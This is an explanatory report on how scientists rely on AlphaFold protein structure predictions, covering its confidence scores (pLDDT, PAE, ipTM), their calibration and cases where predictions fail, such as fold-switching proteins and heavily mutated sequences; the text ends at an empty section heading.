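# Scientific reliance on AI predictions: validation, the spread of errors and governance

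## How predicted protein structures became a shared scientific resource

Scientists in several fields now build on results that an AI model predicted and nobody has measured. Chemists work from lists of predicted materials, and geneticists consult programs that predict whether a mutation causes disease. Protein structures are the largest case. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted more than 200 million structures since 2021, and anyone can download them for free. The public archive of measured structures took 55 years to reach about 260,000.

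### Proteins and the work of measuring them

Proteins are chain-like molecules that carry out most of a living cell's functions. Some, called enzymes, speed up chemical reactions, while others carry oxygen or pass on signals. The links of the chain are amino acids. Biologists call each link a residue and the order of the links the sequence. Most chains fold into a definite three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for instance, needs a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. Many drugs work by occupying such a pocket, and a mutation can cause disease by replacing a residue that holds the fold together.

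For a long time, the only dependable way to learn an unfamiliar protein's shape was to measure it. In the usual method, described in *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research* (Bever, 2026), researchers get cells to make large quantities of one protein, purify it and crystallize it. They then fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy, the main alternative, they freeze the protein and combine many images of it into a three-dimensional map. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee, 2026) reports that this technique accounted for about 40% of new structures in 2024 and 2025. Both methods produce an experimental structure, which is a model of a molecule that researchers have fitted to measured data.

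Determining a protein's structure by experiment typically takes months to years because any step can fail. A protein may be too large, may sit in a cell membrane and be hard to purify, or may have flexible parts that never settle into one position (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from 1971. It passed a quarter of a million entries in March 2026, after more than 20,000 new depositions the year before, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026). By October 2026 PDBe, the archive's European partner, counted 262,513 entries. The archive contains fewer distinct proteins than entries, since many entries show the same protein in a different crystal or with a different molecule attached. In 2021 it covered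 only around 100,000 distinct proteins, while biologists knew billions of protein sequences.

### From a sequence to a predicted structure

A predicted structure is a three-dimensional model of a molecule that a program computes from the molecule's sequence rather than from measurements of it. The idea is nearly as old as the first measured structures. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) traces it to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who asserted that each sequence adopts a specific structure. If so, the sequence should in principle be enough to calculate the shape. Early programs copied the shape of a similar, already measured protein, a method called homology modelling. It works well when the two proteins are closely related and poorly otherwise. In 1994 researchers set up a regular blind contest, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure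 Prediction (CASP), in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public.

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described its design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The program first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein in other organisms and lines up the sequences, position by position, in a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment provides indirect evidence about the protein's shape. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to compensate, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. Positions that change together are therefore likely to be close in space, even when they are far apart along the chain. The program can also use a few measured structures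 of related proteins, where they exist.

A neural network then works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues that comes to represent how they lie relative to each other. The network updates each table from the other through 48 successive blocks. Because the distance between residues A and C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, the network revises the pair entries in triangles, which pushes them towards a set of distances that a real object could have. A second stage turns the tables into a shape. It starts with all residues at a single point, ignoring the chain that connects them, and shifts and rotates each one into place. The whole network runs several times, taking its previous output as an input. It produces a position for every atom except the hydrogens, along with scores estimating the accuracy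 of each part.

The network learned to do this mainly from the PDB. Its developers trained it on structures released up to the end of April 2018, adjusting it to reduce the difference between predicted and measured atom positions, and then added a large set of its own confident predictions to the training material. They wrote very little chemistry into it by hand. Jumper and colleagues describe the output as the structure most likely to appear in a PDB entry, which is not quite the same as the shape a protein has in a living cell. Often this helps. In one CASP case, the model arranged the residues around a zinc ion correctly although it could not represent zinc, presumably because similar sites in the archive contain the metal. But the model also learned the archive's biases and gaps.

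In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms on 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Because the contest sample was small, the developers also tested the model on 3,144 chains from newer PDB entries that had no close relative in the training data, and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences. The network took roughly a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, which made it feasible to predict structures for nearly every known protein.

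AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins, and its first version predicted one chain at a time, but proteins do much of their work while attached to other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a successor that predicts a whole complex at once. The complex can combine proteins with DNA, RNA, ions, chemically modified residues and ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins, including most drugs). AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment than AlphaFold 2 did and builds the shape by a different process, diffusion, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Different random starts can give different answers, so users generate several and rank them by the model's confidence.

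The developers tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 measured complexes of a protein and a ligand, counting a prediction as correct if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position. AlphaFold 3 clearly outperformed Vina, a standard docking program that fits a ligand into a protein structure supplied by the user. Vina had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the protein structure measured in the same complex. AlphaFold 3 was weaker on RNA. On the ten public RNA targets of the 2022 CASP contest, it scored lower than an entry that human experts had helped to prepare.

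### The AlphaFold Database and its users

Most researchers never run the model themselves but look up its results in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which Google DeepMind built with EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data. The database opened in 2021 with about 360,000 predictions from 21 organisms and grew to 214 million the following year. By September 2026 its home page listed over 260 million, or about a thousand for each entry in the PDB. The single-protein predictions come from AlphaFold 2, so most people still consult the older model's results rather than the newer one's. The database has recently added protein complexes, and The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes a first batch of almost two million high-confidence predictions.

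In October 2025 EMBL, the institute's parent organisation, reported over three million users in more than 190 countries. A month later, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reported 4.5 million website users, which suggests that the two counts define a user differently. Neither includes people who encounter the predictions in other software.

### What researchers have gained

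The most cited measure of benefit is coverage, the share of residues in human proteins that have a structural model. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* (Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, 2022) reports that coverage rose from 48% to 76% with AlphaFold. The number of human proteins without any structural model fell from 5,027 to 29.

The 48% consisted of 17% of residues covered by experimental structures and 31% covered by homology models built from more or less distant relatives. Of the 28 percentage points that AlphaFold added, seven were residues that it predicted with low confidence. Under a stricter standard, which admits only close relatives of measured proteins and AlphaFold's most confident predictions, coverage rose from 31% to 50%, still a very large gain for a single year. The gain was smaller for disease-related proteins, because laboratories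 had measured those first. For known cancer genes, confident predictions added only 6 to 8 points.

Predictions have also made measurement easier. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the timing of the wave, and crystallographers need both to compute a structure. They usually estimate the phases from a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. When no similar structure existed, they had to do further experiments. Kovalevskiy and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report an outside test that used AlphaFold predictions as the starting structures in 215 such difficult cases and succeeded in 208. They also describe a discovery that depended on the size of the AlphaFold Database. A team studying a transport system in mycobacteria found an unknown component in its microscope map, traced the rough shape of the chain, and searched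 the database for a match. The search returned a protein called LucB, and the team confirmed the match by showing that LucB purifies together with the rest of the system.

It is less clear whether all this has led to more measured structures. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the group states that it kept full control of the method and the report. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate at which the field determines structures has hardly changed since the release. The two results are compatible, because productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. In that case, the first figure reflects who uses AlphaFold more than what it does for them. The field-wide result seems the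 better guide to the overall effect, and it suggests that predictions have changed how researchers measure structures but have not so far replaced measurement. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, NBER's summary of Hill and Stein's study, reports that the change was strongest for proteins unlike any that had been solved before. By the end of the period, more than half of those new structures started from an AlphaFold-derived template.

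### Dependence and over-reliance

Several parties usually stand between the model and a decision that rests on it. The developer trains the model and publishes tests of its accuracy. The database stores the predictions and displays them with their scores. Other databases then incorporate them, including UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences. Programs also use them to judge how changing one residue affects a protein, and *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) lists Missense3D and FoldX among these. A researcher runs such a program and publishes the result. Finally, a clinician interprets a patient's mutation, or a firm picks a target for a new drug, perhaps without ever looking at the structure.

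Since October 2026, the AlphaFold Database has shown notes on individual residues beside its predictions. To produce them, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI use a second AI model to find mentions of residues in published papers, then transfer the notes from experimental structures to predicted ones. Google DeepMind has meanwhile moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other projects, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* found that scientists were not alarmed, because researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

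Nobody in such a chain can check everything that came before, but this alone is no reason for concern. In a 1985 paper, *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can be rational in believing a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, even if they don't have the evidence and couldn't understand it. One of his examples was a particle physics report with 99 authors, each of whom had to take much of the work on trust. A scientist who refused to depend on others would know less without being more rational.

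Hardwig's argument applies to predicted structures with one complication. In his cases, a claim can be traced back to people who have evidence for that specific claim. Nobody has such evidence for a typical entry in the AlphaFold Database, because nobody has measured that protein's structure. The developers instead have evidence of how often the model is right on proteins that laboratories have measured. Users can reasonably rely on that record, but only for proteins and questions similar to those in the tests.

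Over-reliance means trusting a prediction more than its known accuracy for a given use warrants. A model that shows the overall fold correctly may be good enough for guessing a protein's function but too rough for designing a drug, where an error of 2 ångströms in the binding pocket can decide whether the molecule fits. A firm that commits a drug programme to a low-confidence pocket without further testing has over-relied on the prediction, even if the pocket later turns out to be real.

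## What AlphaFold's confidence scores say and do not say

AlphaFold attaches estimates of its own error to every structure it predicts. For a protein whose structure nobody has measured, these estimates are usually the only evidence of how accurate that particular prediction is. One score estimates the accuracy of the predicted shape around each residue, another the accuracy of the position of one part of the protein relative to another, and a third the accuracy of the predicted fit between two chains. None of them is the probability that the structure is right, though people often read them that way.

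### lDDT and pLDDT

Laying a predicted structure over a measured one and checking how far apart the matching atoms are works badly for proteins with several domains. The largest domain dominates the overlay, so if a second domain sits at a slightly different angle, most of its atoms count as wrong even when its internal shape is perfect. *lDDT* (Mariani, Biasini and colleagues, 2013) avoids the overlay by comparing distances between atoms within each structure. Its score, the local distance difference test, measures how many of the short distances in the measured structure reappear in the predicted one.

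AlphaFold 2 uses a version that looks only at the alpha carbon of each residue, the backbone atom that carries the side chain. For residue *i*, on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is

$$\text{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4\,|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\;\sum_{t\in\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat d_{ij}-d_{ij}|<t\,\big]$$

Here N_i is the set of residues whose alpha carbons lie within 15 ångströms of residue *i* in the measured structure, d is the measured distance between residue *i* and one of these neighbours, and d̂ is the predicted distance. The bracket equals 1 when the two distances differ by less than *t* ångströms and 0 otherwise. A distance off by 0.8 ångströms passes three of the four thresholds and scores 75, and one off by 3 ångströms passes only the loosest and scores 25. The residue's score is the average over its neighbours.

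A model with the wrong fold still scores above zero. Mariani and colleagues built 200 such models by putting the side chains of one protein on the backbone of another, and the median all-atom score was 0.20 out of 1. They chose the 15-ångström limit after testing a range of values on CASP targets with several domains. At that distance the score reflects the general quality of a model but is barely affected by movements of whole domains, so a model can score well with its domains in the wrong places.

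Computing lDDT requires a measured structure, so AlphaFold estimates it with a predicted version, pLDDT. A small extra network produces this estimate from the main network's final description of each residue. The developers trained it to match the real lDDT of AlphaFold's predictions, which they calculated from known structures. Jumper and colleagues checked the result on 10,795 chains newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was almost exactly pLDDT = lDDT, with a correlation of 0.76. For single residues, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 across 2.8 million of them. The score is therefore about right on average, but it leaves nearly half of the variation in lDDT between residues unexplained.

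EMBL-EBI's training page *pLDDT* divides AlphaFold's confidence scores into four bands. Above 90, the backbone and side chains are both usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains point the wrong way. Scores from 50 to 70 are low, and those under 50 are very low. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues introduced the cut-offs at 70 and 90. They chose 90 because 80% of side chains above it had the correct rotation about their first bond. They advise users to read long stretches below 50 as a prediction that the chain is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape, and to ignore the coordinates. About 36% of the residues in human proteins score above 90, and 58% score above 70.

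### PAE and ipTM

Since pLDDT covers only local shape, AlphaFold also outputs the predicted aligned error (PAE). This is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue X when the predicted and real structures are aligned at residue Y. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 such values, which the AlphaFold Database shows as a square plot where dark green means a small expected error. The diagonal is always dark because each residue there is compared with itself, so the useful information is off the diagonal. Two dark blocks along the diagonal with pale areas elsewhere indicate two domains whose shapes are probably right but whose relative position is unknown.

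EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of the human protein mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. Its two domains appear to lie side by side in the three-dimensional view, but the PAE values show that their relative placement is essentially random. Someone who looked only at the picture, or only at pLDDT, could easily base a hypothesis on a contact that does not exist.

For complexes, AlphaFold condenses the PAE values between chains into one number, the interface predicted TM-score (ipTM). The TM-score itself is an older measure of similarity between two structures, with 1 for a perfect match. The calculation is

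$$\text{ipTM}=\max_i\;\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\frac{1}{1+(\text{PAE}_{ij}/d_0)^2}$$

where D_i contains every residue in the chains other than the one that residue *i* belongs to, and d₀ is a distance that depends on the number of residues. A pair with no expected error contributes 1, a pair whose expected error equals d₀ contributes 0.5, and a pair at twice that distance contributes 0.2. The program averages the contributions for each residue and reports the highest average.

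ipTM averages over whole chains, so it depends on parts of the proteins that have nothing to do with the interface. Dunbrack's *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (2025) describes a common case in which users trim two proteins down to the domains that bind each other, run AlphaFold again, and get a higher ipTM for the same predicted interaction because long disordered tails no longer lower the average. Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, counts only pairs of residues with a low PAE and sets d₀ from the size of that region. ipTM still ranks complexes well. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* (Genz and colleagues, 2025) compared the common scores on 223 pairs of proteins with measured structures and found that ipTM and a related score, model confidence, best separated correct predictions from incorrect ones.

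AlphaFold 3 outputs the same kinds of scores, but *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* points out that AlphaFold 3's pLDDT takes all atoms into account, whereas AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a single value based on alpha carbons. A high AlphaFold 2 score is therefore only indirect evidence about a side chain.

### A test against experimental maps

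Most tests of how large the errors are at a given pLDDT compare predictions with models in the PDB, but those models are themselves interpretations. A crystallographer uses experimental data to produce an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and then builds an atomic model to fit it. Parts of the map may be blurred. After AlphaFold's success at CASP, some researchers argued that where a prediction and a deposited model disagree, the prediction might be better.

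Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing both with maps computed without the deposited models. They took 215 crystal structures from a six-month period in 2021 and 2022, all solved with a technique that crystallographers tend to need for harder cases. They recalculated the maps from the original X-ray data, using AlphaFold predictions as the starting point, and kept the 102 highest-quality maps. Any remaining bias from this procedure should favour the predictions.

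The deposited models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with a mean correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Some of the gap came from gentle bending of the whole structure or from domains at the wrong angle. Smoothly warping each prediction towards the deposited model to remove these distortions raised the correlation to 0.67, so more than half of the gap remained. Some individual predictions were excellent, but others were wrong even in places where the confidence score was high. In one enzyme, a run of six residues with pLDDT above 90 missed the density, while the deposited model followed it closely.

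A protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals, so nobody should expect a prediction to match one crystal perfectly. To measure this variation, the researchers compared 926 pairs of high-resolution PDB structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements. The median root-mean-square deviation of the alpha carbons, an average over the whole structure that gives large differences extra weight, was 0.6 ångströms within these pairs and 1.0 ångströms between predictions and deposited models. Distances between nearby atoms were about equally reliable in both comparisons, but predicted distances between atoms roughly 50 ångströms apart were typically off by 0.7 ångströms, compared with 0.4 within the pairs.

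Side chains matter most for drug design and for explaining how enzymes work. To judge them separately from the backbone, Terwilliger and colleagues transferred each predicted side chain onto the backbone of the deposited model. They left out residues with pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Of the remaining side chains, 20% differed clearly from the deposited ones, and 7% were incompatible with the experimental data by a strict statistical test. Within the pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. The 7% is a lower bound, because the test cannot show that a side chain is wrong where the map is unclear. The result also held when they excluded residues whose backbone might have distorted the comparison.

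AlphaFold did no better on the residues biologists care about, even though evolution constrains them most. Terwilliger and colleagues collected the 733 residues named in the original publications on these structures. AlphaFold's predictions for 53 of them (again 7%) were incompatible with the data.

The next table gives the errors in alpha-carbon position after the researchers laid each prediction over the deposited model.

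| pLDDT | Median error (Å) | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms, for comparison | 0.3 | 5% |

The score is informative, since the typical error rises steadily as pLDDT falls. But the errors have a long tail, so the median error alone gives too favourable a picture. Most residues scoring above 90 are very close to their measured position, while a minority are far from it.

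The sample was easy in that 86% of residues scored above 90, more than twice the share in human proteins. Only 2% scored below 70, so the figures for the lower bands are less certain. The researchers also ran AlphaFold 2 on single chains and without templates. For the 81 proteins where they could compare their predictions with those in the AlphaFold Database, both sets were equally far from the deposited models, so templates seem to have made little difference. The results therefore apply fairly directly to the single-protein entries that most people look up, but they do not establish error rates for AlphaFold 3 or for complexes. Later studies have looked more closely at low-scoring regions, which were nearly absent here, and tested how often interface scores are right.

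### From one residue to a binding site

Researchers rarely depend on a single residue. Suppose an enzyme's active site consists of ten residues, all with pLDDT above 90, and a chemist needs every one of them to be within 2 ångströms of its true position. According to the table, each has a 10% chance of being farther off than that. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are within 2 ångströms is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the residues are always either all wrong or all right, the chance is 90%.

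Real proteins lie between the two. A misplaced loop puts several residues in the wrong place, as in the enzyme with six bad residues in a row, and a tilted domain can shift a whole pocket without changing its internal shape. Such shared errors move the estimate for the whole site towards 90%. But an active site often brings together residues from distant parts of the chain, and their errors may not occur together. The same calculation for two crystal structures of one protein gives 60% to 95%, so part of the uncertainty comes from proteins themselves. "All residues above 90" does not mean in either case that the site as a whole is 90% certain, and pLDDT cannot be used to work out how strongly the errors are correlated.

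### What low scores can mean

A region may have a low pLDDT because it is disordered or because it has a definite shape that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict, according to EMBL-EBI. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered, and in their tests pLDDT detected disorder about as well as the best specialised program. They also found that accuracy drops in chains with many contacts to other proteins. Such a chain may fold only when its partner is present, and a single-chain prediction leaves the partner out.

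Coordinates in low-scoring regions vary in how useful they are. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, surveyed AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. They sorted residues with pLDDT below 70 by packing, which is how tightly a residue fits against other parts of the structure, and by geometry, which is whether bond angles and backbone twists take values that occur in real proteins.

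Regions with good packing and normal geometry look like ordinary folded protein, and Williams and colleagues call them near-predictive. Some are nearly correct. The best examples come from a large human complex that helps start protein synthesis. AlphaFold gave one of its subunits a low score and another a very low score, yet both predictions aligned well with a structure that an independent group had measured by electron microscopy. The survey found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but the PDB contained a structure covering a substantial part of the low-scoring residues for only 35 of them, so it is hard to establish how often such regions are nearly correct. One possible reason for the lack of structures is that many of these regions are difficult to measure because they fold only under certain conditions, such as when they bind another molecule.

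At the opposite extreme is "barbed wire", where the chain runs in wide loops that touch nothing, with bond angles and twists that no real protein could sustain. These coordinates have no predictive value, even as one possible shape among many. Williams and colleagues suspect that barbed wire appears when the network effectively makes no prediction and strings the residues together in a default arrangement. They label a rarer, related pattern "unphysical", which includes places where the chain passes through itself.

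Pseudostructure is more likely to mislead because its geometry is acceptable and parts of it resemble helices and strands, the standard building blocks of protein structure. The AlphaFold Database's viewer even draws many of these parts as neat ribbons. But the helices are stretched, the strands have no partners, and the hydrogen bonds that would hold them in place are weak or missing. Pseudostructure is common in signal peptides, short segments that direct a protein to its destination in the cell, so it may reflect something real about the sequence, but the predicted shape should not be trusted.

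A stricter pLDDT cut-off can remove most barbed wire, which scores below 50, but it can't cleanly separate pseudostructure, which scores anywhere from 20 to 70, from the near-predictive regions that overlap with it. Williams and colleagues built their packing and geometry checks into Phenix, a widely used crystallography package, so that users can separate the types automatically. They still consider a simple cut-off at 70 sufficient for most purposes. Their categories describe AlphaFold 2 and apply only partly to AlphaFold 3, which may make unreliable regions harder to spot by building folded-looking structure where AlphaFold 2 left obvious barbed wire.

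### Calibration

A confidence score can be used to rank predictions, so that the better ones tend to come first, or to estimate how likely each prediction is to be correct. The second use requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the predictions given a probability of 80% should be correct. A score can rank predictions well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score in a calibrated set would keep the ranking the same but make the probabilities too low.

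pLDDT is calibrated in the limited sense that it matches the true lDDT on average. Researchers often treat ipTM as a probability, for example by using a cut-off of 0.8 to select complexes for the laboratory, although its developers never fitted it to the probability of any event. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, measured how inaccurate ipTM is as a probability and tested a remedy.

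They judged each predicted interface by DockQ, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how well it agrees with the measured complex. By convention, a DockQ of at least 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium and 0.80 is high quality. Many more complexes reach 0.23 than reach 0.80, so an ipTM value cannot be both the probability of reaching 0.23 and the probability of reaching 0.80.

The remedy is isotonic regression, which starts with predictions whose true quality is known and labels each as a pass or a failure at the chosen DockQ threshold. It then fits a step function to these outcomes as closely as possible, with the constraint that the function never decreases as ipTM rises. The function's value at a given ipTM is the estimated probability of passing. Each threshold needs its own fit, but AlphaFold does not need retraining.

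Sagadinov and colleagues used three datasets:

- For antibodies bound to their targets, they fitted the staircase on 269,105 AlphaFold 3 predictions of 7,045 complexes. They tested it on 62,681 predictions of 1,257 complexes from a later period.
- A general set held 5,496 observations on 1,922 complexes, predicted with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for several chains. Here they fitted on four fifths of the complexes and tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation.
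- From the AlphaFold Database they took 304 predicted complexes with a measured counterpart. To these they first applied the staircase from the general set unchanged.

They summarised the results as the expected calibration error, which the table shows in percentage points. To compute it, one groups predictions into ten bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between that probability and the actual share of successes, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

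| Dataset | DockQ threshold | ipTM read as a probability | After isotonic calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antibodies and targets | 0.23 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| | 0.49 | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| | 0.80 | 33.4 | 1.3 |
| General complexes | 0.23 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| | 0.49 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| | 0.80 | 44.3 | 1.2 |
| AlphaFold Database, using the general staircase | 0.23 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| | 0.49 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| | 0.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |

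The method worked very well within the first two datasets. Raw ipTM was worst at the strictest threshold, where it was off by 44 points on the general complexes. A laboratory that used it to estimate how many of its selected complexes were of high quality would have greatly overestimated the number. But ipTM already ranked complexes well, placing a complex that passed above one that failed about nine times out of ten.

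The third dataset is closer to normal use, because users usually apply a score to proteins unlike those used to calibrate it. On this dataset, the stepped calibration curve fitted to other data did worse than raw ipTM at two of the three thresholds. Dunbrack's ipSAE, the best of the scores tested for ranking the AlphaFold Database complexes, was the worst for the antibodies.

Fitting a new staircase on local examples helped, and surprisingly few were needed. With about 30 measured complexes from the AlphaFold Database, calibration error fell below that of raw ipTM at the two lower thresholds, and as few as five were enough for a clear improvement at the strictest one. For the antibodies, 50 labelled predictions helped, and the benefit levelled off at 500 to 1,000. Many of these were repeated predictions of the same complex, so they covered a smaller number of different complexes.

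Thirty measured complexes are easy to obtain for a well-studied family of proteins but unavailable for a family that nobody has measured. The probabilities also apply only to proteins that bind. All the complexes in the study were real, and Sagadinov and colleagues left out the AlphaFold Database's controls, which included 250 pairs of chains that do not interact. A calibrated value of 0.8 therefore estimates how likely the interface is to be accurate if the two proteins bind, but someone screening thousands of possible partners does not yet know which ones do. Because the staircase cannot change the order of the predictions, the wrong structures that have a high ipTM also get a high probability.

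## Where structure predictions fail without warning

A low confidence score is a reason for caution, but some wrong predictions have ordinary or high scores, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from good ones. Researchers have found many of these errors by testing models on problems with a known answer, such as proteins with two measured folds, or on problems where chemistry rules out the usual answer, such as a binding pocket filled with bulky residues.

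Much of this work concerns memorisation, in which a model reproduces structures seen in training instead of inferring them from general principles. Such a model can do very well on proteins that resemble those in the PDB, but it goes wrong when a sequence resembles a known one and the molecule behaves differently. The developers also trained the confidence score on the PDB, so the score can be wrong in the same cases.

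### Proteins with two folds

Most proteins have one stable fold, but fold switchers have two. Part of the chain changes from one fold to the other when, for example, the protein binds a partner or the temperature changes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 fold switchers. The PDB held both structures of each protein before the tested version of AlphaFold 2 was trained, so the training data probably included both. A protein counted as a success only if the predictions matched both folds in the region that switches.

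The researchers ran AlphaFold 2 in several modes and AlphaFold 3 with the proteins' binding partners. They also used two techniques that alter the sequence alignment so that AlphaFold 2 produces more varied structures. From more than 280,000 predictions, they recovered both folds for 32 proteins, or 35%. This figure is generous, because a protein counted as a success if any one of the methods found both folds. Standard runs of the two models together recovered both folds for 21% of the proteins, and AlphaFold 3 alone did so for only seven proteins.

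Selecting by confidence made the results worse. The most successful technique, AF-cluster, splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes predictions from each group. About 30% of its structures matched neither measured fold, compared with nearly 70% of its top-ranked structures. It found the less common fold of 18 proteins, but only seven remained when the researchers kept just the high-confidence predictions. The usual practice of generating many structures and keeping the best-scoring ones would therefore discard most of the correct alternatives.

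Some of the unmatched structures could be real shapes that nobody has measured. Chakravarty and colleagues checked this for PimA, an enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium. PimA has two known intermediate shapes between its stable folds, and none of about 1,400 predictions resembled either one.

The researchers then tested seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. About 280,000 more predictions produced one success, on the closest relative of RfaH, a protein whose two folds are both in the PDB. Seven proteins are too few to give a reliable failure rate. A later technique, AFSample2, found the missing fold of one of the seven, a designed protein called Sa1. But the PDB already held a related protein with that fold, so the result does not rule out memorisation.

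RfaH provides the most direct evidence that AlphaFold memorises. One end of this bacterial protein folds into helices in the inactive whole protein but into strands when produced by itself. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold only the sequence of this end, with no alignment to supply evolutionary evidence, and stopped it after a single pass, before it could refine its answer. All 25 predictions were helical, which matches the PDB structure of the whole protein but is wrong for the isolated end.

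The same problem can arise in a protein that keeps its fold. Cereblon, a human protein that several cancer drugs bind, is open when unbound and closed when bound to a ligand. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

AlphaFold 2 was accurate on thousands of chains with no close relative in its training data, which it could not have achieved by memorisation alone. However, the results above show that a confident prediction gives one shape the protein can take and does not rule out others.

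### Heavily mutated proteins

A model that had learned what holds a protein together should stop predicting the original structure once enough of the residues that stabilise it are replaced. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, using 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training cut-off, half of them single chains and half complexes. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in each, concentrating on the middle of the chain, which is more likely to end up in the protein's core. They chose replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one.

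They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original sequence, counting a TM-score of at least 0.5 as the same fold. With 40% of residues replaced, single chains still kept their fold on average, as did more than 40% of the complexes. Interfaces between chains changed sooner, and about half no longer matched the original with 20% of residues replaced. The mean ranking score, which AlphaFold 3 uses to order its predictions, fell from 0.73 at 5% mutation to 0.62 at 20%. Users commonly treat anything above 0.6 as high confidence, so the score fell too slowly to be a useful warning.

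The study compares predictions with other predictions, so it measures how little the output changes and cannot give an error rate. Nobody made these mutants or measured their structures, and some with only a few replacements may well keep their fold. Natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their residues differ, but evolution has removed the changes that would have destroyed it. Feldman and colleagues picked destructive changes on purpose, and it is hard to believe that most of the proteins would keep their fold with such changes at 40% of their residues. At a minimum, an unchanged AlphaFold prediction is not evidence that a mutation is harmless.

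The most likely explanation is the alignment of related sequences. In the main experiment, the researchers mutated the target sequence but left its alignment unchanged, so most of the input still described the original fold. Reusing the alignment does not seem to have caused the result, however. When Feldman and colleagues built new alignments for all the mutants, the predictions changed slightly less than before, presumably because the search still found the original protein's relatives.

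Meta's ESMFold, which uses no alignment, responded much more sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 overall, and a prediction that changes more is not necessarily right. But its internal workings suggest more than recall. Bau Lab's *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* reports that the network first builds a chemical description of how residues interact and then works out the geometry, and that altering that description changes the predicted shape.

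Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's ranking score for single chains tended to be higher when the protein's measured structure closely resembled one in the PDB before the cut-off (a correlation of 0.39). Sequence similarity made no difference. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it does not prove that the confidence is misplaced, because familiar folds may be easier to predict. It is still a reason for caution with unusual proteins.

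### Charged residues in the core

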